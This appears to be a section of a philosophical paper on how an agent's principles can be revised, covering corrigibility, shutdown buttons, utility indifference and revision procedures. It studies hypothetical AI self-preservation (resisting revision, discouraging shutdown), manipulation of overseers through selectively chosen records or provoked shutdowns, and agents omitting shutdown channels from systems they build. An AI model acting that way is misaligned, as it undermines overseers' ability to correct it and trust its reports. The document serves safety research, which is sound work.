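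Bostrom also lists four situations in which an agent may change its own final goals. It may need to win others' trust, as with the commitments above. It may want to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about its goals. It may have a final goal about what its goals should be, such as becoming compassionate. Finally, storing or processing part of its utility function may take too much memory or computation if that part is unlikely ever to matter. This last case is worrying for principles. A robot short of memory might delete a rule about a deadly drug interaction because the rule almost never applies.

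The argument also assumes that the agent can recognise a revision as something it could prevent. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to shut down at the press of a button, but difficulties begin when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. If a medication robot's plan library contains only plans for giving medicine, filing records and calling nurses, the robot has no way to resist an update, though it might if it could invent its own plans.

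### Why a goal resists revision and a filter may not

In a BDI logic, resistance to revision can follow from the word "always". Let φ be Principle 1, d → v, and let r mean that the robot accepts a proposed revision tonight. Suppose the robot believes that there will be an emergency without verification tomorrow, and that it will then give the dose if it has accepted the revision. In Cohen and Levesque's linear time, the argument is:

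1. The robot has Principle 1 as a standing goal: GOAL(□φ).
2. It believes that accepting the revision leads to a violation: BEL(r → ◇¬φ).
3. By realism, whatever it believes is also a goal: GOAL(r → ◇¬φ).
4. Since □φ and ◇¬φ contradict each other, it has the goal of not accepting: GOAL(¬r).

Rao and Georgeff's strong realism blocks step 3, but the conclusion follows again under their two-way condition, which also requires every goal-accessible world to be a sub-world of a belief-accessible one.

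The argument fails without Step 2, because if the robot thinks there may never be another emergency, accepting the exception is compatible with always keeping Principle 1. An agent that minimises expected violations would still resist the exception, because even a small chance of a violation counts against accepting it. The argument also applies only to revisions that loosen the principle. A robot with the goal □(d → v) has no such reason to resist a new rule that two pharmacists must verify each prescription.

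Making the goal about the robot's own conduct does not remove the conflict, because the goal "I never give an unverified dose" also covers the doses the robot would give tomorrow under its revised principles. The conflict depends on whether the principle covers future acts or only the present one.

| How the designer writes Principle 1 | Accepting the revision tonight | Refusing it |
|---|---|---|
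| As a goal that it always hold | Conflicts with the goal | Fits the goal |
| As a filter on complete histories | Forbidden | Permitted |
| As a filter on present acts | Permitted | Permitted |
| As a filter on present acts that also bans accepting looser principles | Forbidden | Permitted |

A filter on complete histories excludes accepting the update tonight because of the dose that follows tomorrow. A filter on present acts excludes only giving an unverified dose now, so it lets the robot accept the update. When the emergency comes tomorrow, the robot's principles permit the dose, so the robot never breaks a principle that it has at the time.

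A filter on present acts therefore does not make the robot cooperative. The robot can still accept or refuse, depending on its other goals. If it wants to relieve pain, it may even seek looser principles, since they would let it treat more patients. It might exaggerate the number of emergencies in a report to the safety office. Principle 2 forbids false records, but the robot could mislead the office by selecting which true ones to include.

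### Building an agent that accepts correction

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent also does not deceive or manipulate them, it repairs safety measures or reports that they have broken, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other agents. To study the problem in a small model, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and ask for a utility function with five properties:

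1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button or cause someone else to do so.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goals.

Shutdown is a crude form of correction, but a button that replaced the agent's principles would raise the same problems. The obvious approach is to use one utility function until someone presses the button and another afterward. It is difficult to choose how much a shutdown should be worth. In this example, the agent can work normally, or it can do slightly worse work while discouraging or provoking a press. Let c be the value of shutting down after a press.

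| Action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5 + 0.5c |
| Discourage a press | 9 | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, discouraging a press is better than working normally. If c is above 10.25, provoking one is better, and the agent might do harm on purpose so that someone switches it off. As manipulation becomes easier, both limits move towards 10. Setting c to exactly 10 removes both incentives.

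The right value of c changes with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and so gains a reason to avoid being shut down. They therefore examine utility indifference, a method that adjusts the value automatically. Armstrong (2010) introduced the idea in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI could try to take control of the detonator or the person, so the aim is to make it indifferent to the explosion.

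In the version Soares and colleagues examine, U_N is the normal utility function and U_S is the one that rewards shutting down. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E is the expected value. The first term compensates the agent with the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. Every action then has the same overall expected utility whether or not someone presses the button. The agent shuts down when someone presses it, and will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

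But the agent now chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button, which has two bad results. The first concerns the agents it creates. In the paper's example, an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey shutdown commands takes a little extra effort, which is wasted if nobody will press the button, so the agent leaves the feature out, however dangerous that is. A medication robot that programmed a second dispenser could similarly omit the channel through which the safety office sends new principles.

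The second result is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The agent builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands. A robot might likewise arrange for the safety office to replace its principles whenever an evening is going badly.

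Soares and colleagues think that a different kind of conditional reasoning might remove the incentive to manage the news. The failure to preserve shutdown behaviour seems harder to fix, because an agent that acts exactly like a normal agent until the shutdown button is pressed will not make sacrifices for what happens afterwards. It is also unclear how large those sacrifices should be. An agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

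They also reject penalties for deception, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to look for methods that the definition of "deception" does not cover. The same objection applies to a filter with rules such as "install any update from the safety office" and "do not mislead the safety office". If an update conflicts with the robot's goals, the robot has a reason to look for acts that follow the wording of these rules but defeat their purpose. The danger is small if the robot can use only plans that a person has written and checked, and it grows with the robot's ability to find new ones.

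Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes how an agent should treat any switch between two utility functions, such as a shutdown switch. The agent should want to preserve the switch and how it works, even if it can modify itself, but should not want to prevent people from using the switch or cause them to use it. A different approach is to make shutdown the agent's own goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such an agent would simply press its off-button if it could, and that its incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down is a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues suggest. This approach could make a dangerous agent stop, but it helps less with revising principles, because the agent has to keep working after the revision.

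### Agents that reason about their own values

All these designs assume that people should decide which principles an agent ends up with. An opposing view is that the agent should apply what it has learned about reasoning to its own values. The designer gives it an initial evaluation, a function that assigns a number to each state of the world, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. It also learns to carry out steps of reasoning and occasionally uses them to update the evaluation, so it may end up valuing something its designer did not intend.

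For example, a robot might begin by assigning a low value to every history that contains an unverified dose. After learning why hospitals verify prescriptions, it might conclude that harm to patients is what matters and raise the value of histories in which the dose is harmless. An engineer could try something similar with a language model by asking it which training objective would make a model's answers more ethical, then training a new model on that objective.

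A robot that has learned to reason under uncertainty could treat its own values as uncertain, whereas one that perfectly follows its designer's rules also copies the designer's mistakes. The first robot might also be harder to misuse, because a value that many other beliefs support is difficult to change, while anyone with access to a file of rules can replace them. That support would also make it hard for the hospital to correct the robot if it reasoned its way to a bad conclusion.

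Despite Bostrom's argument, such an agent might not keep its original values, because it may update them without first asking whether the change serves them. He notes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. Some people decide to have a child expecting to value the child in a way they do not yet. But an agent that can predict its next update can also ask whether its present values would favour that update. It would then have a reason to stop the updates, unless it valued continuing to reason about what it should value.

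It is also unclear what evidence should guide the updates. The robot can observe whether patients recover after a dose, but it cannot determine by observation how much a truthful record matters compared with a patient's comfort. Its conclusions will depend on its initial evaluation and on what it happens to learn, and the design does not guarantee that a change is an improvement. Experiments could measure how far agents with different starting values converge, but the agents might all converge on the same mistake.

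Soares and colleagues raise a related problem for agents that are uncertain about their utility functions. Suppose the programmers tell a system to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people. The mistake is in the instruction to satisfy people, but the system is uncertain only about what satisfies them.

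### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff's 1991 Tileworld experiments offer some evidence on how often an agent should reconsider its plans. A "bold" agent finishes its current task before deliberating again, while a "cautious" agent deliberates at every clock tick. Cariani prefers "stubborn" to "bold", because boldness could equally mean willingness to change plans.

A made-up example shows why bold agents did better in a slowly changing world and cautious ones in a fast-changing world. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, and each step and each round of deliberation takes one tick. A bold agent deliberates once and reaches the hole after 11 ticks. A cautious agent deliberates before every step and needs 20. But if the hole disappears after three steps, the cautious agent notices before taking a fourth, while the bold agent walks the remaining seven steps to an empty square.

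Cariani considers rules based only on elapsed time too crude, because the need to reconsider depends on what has changed. A later Tileworld rule, from Schut and colleagues, divides the agent's average distance from all squares by the number of new holes since it last deliberated. The agent keeps its intention if the result is larger than its distance from its target hole. For example, suppose the target is four steps away and the average distance is 12. With two new holes, the result is 12/2 = 6, so the agent keeps its target. With four, it is 12/4 = 3, so the agent reconsiders. Cariani doubts that these figures are good estimates of what deliberation is worth, since they leave out how many points each hole is worth and how close the new holes are.

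These results bear only indirectly on principles. Tileworld agents choose new targets, but they never change the scoring rules, which are the part of the simulation most like a principle. An agent that could change them might award itself points for standing still, and its score would no longer measure how well it was doing. The simulation also has no one who relies on the agent to keep its target or tries to trick it into choosing another.

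The trade-off between stability and responsiveness does carry over to principles. If the conditions that justify a principle change slowly, frequent review takes effort and gives manipulators more opportunities while correcting few mistakes. A hospital cannot use the experiments to decide whether to review its robot's principles every month or every year.

### Designs between fixed and open

A designer can fix some parts of the robot's principles and leave others open.

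| Design | What stays fixed | What can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in exceptions | All principles and their exceptions | Nothing | The designer must foresee every exception |
| Fixed core | A few principles | All the others | A mistake in the core is permanent |
| Outside authority | Who may revise | Any principle | The authority may be mistaken or deceived |
| Fixed procedure | How revisions happen | Any principle | Many small steps can add up to a large change |

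**Built-in exceptions** keep every advantage of a fixed P, including proofs that cover the exceptions. But the number of cases grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is an emergency or whether the pharmacy is open, can combine in 1,024 ways, and the designer may overlook a combination in which the exceptions give the wrong result.

**A fixed core** divides the permitted set into two parts. Let C be the histories that satisfy the core, and R(s) the histories that satisfy the revisable principles in situation s. The permitted set is then:

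P(s) = C ∩ R(s)

Every permitted history satisfies the core, however R changes. If the program blocks violations of the core regardless of what R contains, one proof that it complies with the core covers all future revisions of R. The robot still needs to reject any change to R that would leave it without a permitted option.

The core should contain only principles that the robot can always follow and that people are unlikely to want to change. Principle 1 meets the first condition, because the robot can always withhold the dose, but it fails the second if the hospital may later want an exception for emergencies. Principle 2 fails the first condition, because a software fault can make a truthful record impossible. "Never file a record you believe to be false" is a better candidate if the robot can always leave a record unfiled.

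Letting an outside authority revise the principles allows people to correct mistakes nobody foresaw. The robot could accept new principles only in a signed message from the safety office and follow its old ones until one arrives. This protects it from persuasive visitors, but not from a mistake by the office or a stolen signature. Requiring signatures from two people reduces both risks but slows urgent changes. The robot may also supply much of the information the office uses, so this design depends on the robot having no incentive to mislead the office.

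If principles are revised by a fixed procedure, staff cannot know what P will be next year, but they know how it can change and how much notice they will get. For example, a new principle might take effect after 30 days if no pharmacist objects. A procedure that limits each change may still allow a large change over time. If the hospital may raise the maximum dose by up to 10 percent a month, the maximum can more than triple in a year, since 1.1¹² is about 3.14. A fixed core that includes an absolute maximum dose would prevent this.

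These designs work best together. The hospital could put an absolute maximum dose in the core, build in the exceptions it can foresee, and let the safety office revise everything else through a fixed procedure. The core limits the damage from a bad revision, and the office can deal with problems the exceptions don't cover.

### What governs the revision procedure

The procedure for revising principles may itself be mistaken. If the hospital can revise it, some further procedure must govern that revision, and the same question arises again. There are three ways to respond:

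- **Stop at a fixed procedure.** All the objections to fixed principles then apply to that procedure. If it requires approval from an office that the hospital later closes, nobody can revise the robot's principles.
- **Add another procedure at each level.** A robot cannot store an endless list of separate procedures, and a finite list has a top level that nothing governs.
- **Let the procedure govern itself.** The same rule then covers changes to the principles and changes to the rule.

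The third option avoids the regress but offers less protection than it seems to. If every revision needs three signatures, three people could sign a revision that lowers the number to one, perhaps to save time. One person could then remove Principle 1. Both steps follow the procedure in force at the time, although the three people who approved the first may not have wanted to change Principle 1. The designer could require five signatures for changes to the procedure, but this helps only if changing that requirement also takes five signatures, and five people could still remove every safeguard.

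In practice, the regress ends outside the robot. Hospital managers appoint the safety office, laws limit what the managers may do, and an engineer with access to the robot's memory can bypass its procedures. Whether P counts as fixed therefore depends on which situations the designer treats as reachable. However the designer programmed the robot, P can be the same in every reachable situation only if the model leaves out an engineer who can rewrite the robot's memory.
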